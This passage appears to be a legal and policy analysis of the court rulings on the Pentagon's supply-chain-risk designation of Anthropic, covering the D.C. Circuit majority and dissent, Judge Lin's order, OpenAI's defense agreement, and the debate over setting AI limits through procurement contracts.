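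The department's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, a claim it based partly on the company's criticism in the press. Lin held that the department had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speech the First Amendment protects, and had punished the company without first giving it a hearing. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. The record contained no mention of officials considering a less intrusive measure.

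Besides the designation, her order blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Section 3252 lets the secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive systems, but it does not let him stop a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude in its accounts department. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

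### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial control of military technology during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May argument, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

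Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in section 4713. The majority took it to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and took "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. On that reading, a supplier that trains a model to refuse certain tasks can be a supply chain risk even if its intentions are good.

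In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority cited the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, the times those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users, and the two sides' disagreement over its use in an overseas operation. Lin had given much less weight to the refusals. In one incident, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem.

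The courts' descriptions of Claude are compatible, because the two disputed prohibitions existed only in the contract, but Anthropic's training also affects what Claude will do. Anthropic pointed out that it had no "kill switch" for a deployed model. The majority replied that the department would need new versions, which Anthropic would train, and could not use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber".

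The department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, but a test can easily miss a rare refusal. The military therefore has good reason to care who trains its models. But that reason applies to every developer, so the department also needed a reason to distrust Anthropic in particular.

The majority attributed the designation to the failed negotiation. It noted that the department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy throughout 2024 and 2025, and had kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026. The department acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. "The nub of this dispute was contractual," Katsas wrote, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The majority therefore rejected the First Amendment claim.

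The majority also excused the lack of advance notice. The department had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, considered the company's response and, on June 3, refused to reverse its decision, so the majority thought an earlier hearing would have made no difference. On less intrusive measures, it accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

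### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute and did not reach the constitutional claims. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and argued that it means deliberate subversion by deceptive means. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and put them in a contract.

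Her most practical objection was that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same designation. Under the majority's reading, any contractor that is willing and able to enforce a restriction the department considers unreasonable is a supply chain risk.

The text gives some support to both readings. Congress wrote "any person" in section 4713, where the older defense statute says "an adversary", and it put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs. But a definition that ignores motive has hardly any limits. Even a safety filter an agency requested would "deny" some of the product's functions. Suppliers would then be protected mainly by the written findings on necessity and alternatives, which the majority reviewed with considerable deference. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the legislative history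 also fits the majority's dictionary definition poorly.

### Where the two rulings conflict

The government told the D.C. Circuit in September that the designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The majority agreed and said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so the two courts can both be right about the definitions.

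Their accounts of why the department acted are harder to reconcile. Lin thought the department was trying to make a public example of a critic, while Katsas thought it was reacting as a customer whose contract term had been refused. They differ partly because Lin was also reviewing the president's ban and the order to contractors. A refused term explains why the department would stop using Claude, but it is a weaker explanation for forbidding a contractor to use Claude in work unrelated to the military.

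Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November, with no public sign of a settlement. In the California case, the government had appealed an injunction that Lin granted in March (Anthropic, *Brief of Petitioner*, 2026).

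### The right to buy from someone else

Neither ruling requires an agency to buy from a supplier whose terms it rejects. Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Amodei had accepted this during the negotiations and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The lawsuits concern what else the government can do to a supplier that refuses its demands.

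The department could simply have ended its agreement with Anthropic, which would have cost the company at most the unspent part of $200 million. The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld also keeps Claude out of other contractors' work for the department. Hegseth's order to contractors would also have cut Anthropic off from their private business. Anthropic says its designation has cost it billions of dollars, according to Reuters.

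A supplier that keeps a safety limit now risks losing much more than the contract itself. Some suppliers will drop the limit. Others may avoid defense work altogether, which would leave the department with fewer models to choose from.

The benefits agency can still buy an assistant built on Claude, because Lin blocked the government-wide ban. If the supplier's usage policy forbids using the assistant to decide claims and the agency later wants to use it that way, the agency can negotiate, or choose a different supplier when the contract ends. The heads of civilian agencies can also use Section 4713, but the head of the benefits agency would have to find that excluding the supplier was necessary to protect national security. That would be very hard to justify for software that answers questions about benefits.

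### What OpenAI's agreement adds to existing law

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department just after Anthropic's deadline passed. It published extracts on February 28 in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and, after public criticism, amended the terms within days. The agreement lets the department use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI said it ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using the models to direct autonomous weapons.

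Much of the published text restates existing rules. The department may not use the system to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. But the department writes its own policy, and its directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them. The directive requires only that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If the department relaxed the directive, this part of the contract would probably become less strict too.

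Restating a rule in a contract still has some value. Breaking the law then also breaches the contract, which gives OpenAI a reason to stop supplying the department. A contract can also preserve a rule that officials later repeal. OpenAI said its agreement refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stood when it was signed. The extracts support this most clearly for the requirement to test autonomous systems, which cites the January 2023 version of the directive. Several other references have no date, so the department could argue that they mean the rules in force at the time of use.

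The amendment on surveillance goes further, barring the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by deliberately tracking them with personal data bought from brokers. Existing law often permits such tracking. However, because of the words "intentionally" and "deliberately", the amendment does not protect Americans whose information the department collects while looking for someone else. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service.

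OpenAI's control over deployment could matter more than any of this wording. The company said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety software, and involve employees with security clearances. A cloud-only model could not run on board a weapon that has to work without a network connection. Software that screens requests might also detect and block prohibited uses, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov.

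But screening software checks only the request, which usually doesn't reveal its purpose. An analyst who asks a model to match 10,000 names to addresses might be looking for foreign agents or for people who attended a protest. A model in the cloud can also pick targets for a networked weapon. Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in a message to employees quoted in Lin's order, although he was writing about a rival on the day his own company lost the department's business.

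Such control also creates a legal risk. The D.C. Circuit majority treated Anthropic's ability to shape future versions of Claude as a way of denying the department a function. A company that can block individual requests on its own servers can deny functions more directly. OpenAI's position is safer because the department agreed to the arrangement, but a later secretary who disliked the filters could still cite the decision.

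### The case against supplier vetoes

The department's best argument is that military decisions should be made by people who answer to the public. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a secretary of war and cut the department's budget, but neither has the same power over the chief executive of an AI company. If every supplier could add its own prohibitions, the military would have to check a different set of rules for each model, and might discover a disagreement in the middle of an operation.

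Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the department, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC* (2026) that courts should review claims of national security and that a company may criticize the government or decline its business. But he objects to a vendor that the military depends on keeping control over lawful uses. The D.C. Circuit majority similarly concluded, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026), that the president and the secretary must balance the risk of an overly restricted model against that of an unrestricted one.

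This is a strong argument for letting the department reject Anthropic's terms, but a weaker one for the designation, because a customer that buys elsewhere is no longer subject to Anthropic's veto. The argument also depends on the law already prohibiting what it should. Anthropic's main point about surveillance was that the law does not, because legislators wrote it before software could easily combine scattered records into a profile of almost anyone.

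### Is contract the right place for these rules?

Tillipman's criticism of "regulation by contract" applies to both the supplier and the agency. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, she objects that private negotiations are settling questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons that call for public deliberation. The resulting rules also differ between suppliers and last only as long as the agreement. Events in early 2026 support her, since the limits on one department's surveillance depended on which company's model it used, and OpenAI's limits changed within days.

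Other scholars see more promise in procurement. Lavi Ben Dor and Cary Coglianese argue in *Procurement as AI Governance* (2021) that agencies can use contracts to demand the information and audits they need to oversee AI built by private firms. Without such terms, a supplier can use trade secrecy to keep an agency from explaining its own decisions.

Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argue in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that the design of a machine learning system often contains policy choices, and that agencies leave those choices to vendors because they see themselves as just buying a product. A tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, for example, requires someone to decide how to weigh wrongly detaining people against wrongly releasing them. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to make such choices openly, with technical expertise and public participation, and to buy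 systems whose assumptions users can examine and challenge.

Their proposal would suit the benefits agency. Whether its assistant should answer an ambiguous eligibility question or send the claimant to staff is partly a policy choice. The agency could publish its definition of a harmful answer in draft and ask claimants' organizations to comment before it issues the solicitation. This would take a few weeks and might reveal harms that the agency's specialists had missed.

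The same approach would have helped less in the dispute over Claude. The benefits agency wants its supplier to meet the 1% limit, so it has some reason to check. Anthropic's prohibitions restricted the customer itself, which had no wish to enforce them, and Anthropic could neither detect nor stop violations. Public consultation would not have changed that. We think Tillipman is right that limits on the government's own surveillance and use of force need legislation, because a statute would apply whichever model the department bought and would still apply after the contract ended.

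Until Congress acts, a supplier's refusal can at least draw attention to what the law allows. The public criticism that led OpenAI to tighten its surveillance terms might never have arisen if Anthropic had quietly accepted "all lawful uses". But a company that depended on defense work could hardly have afforded to refuse.
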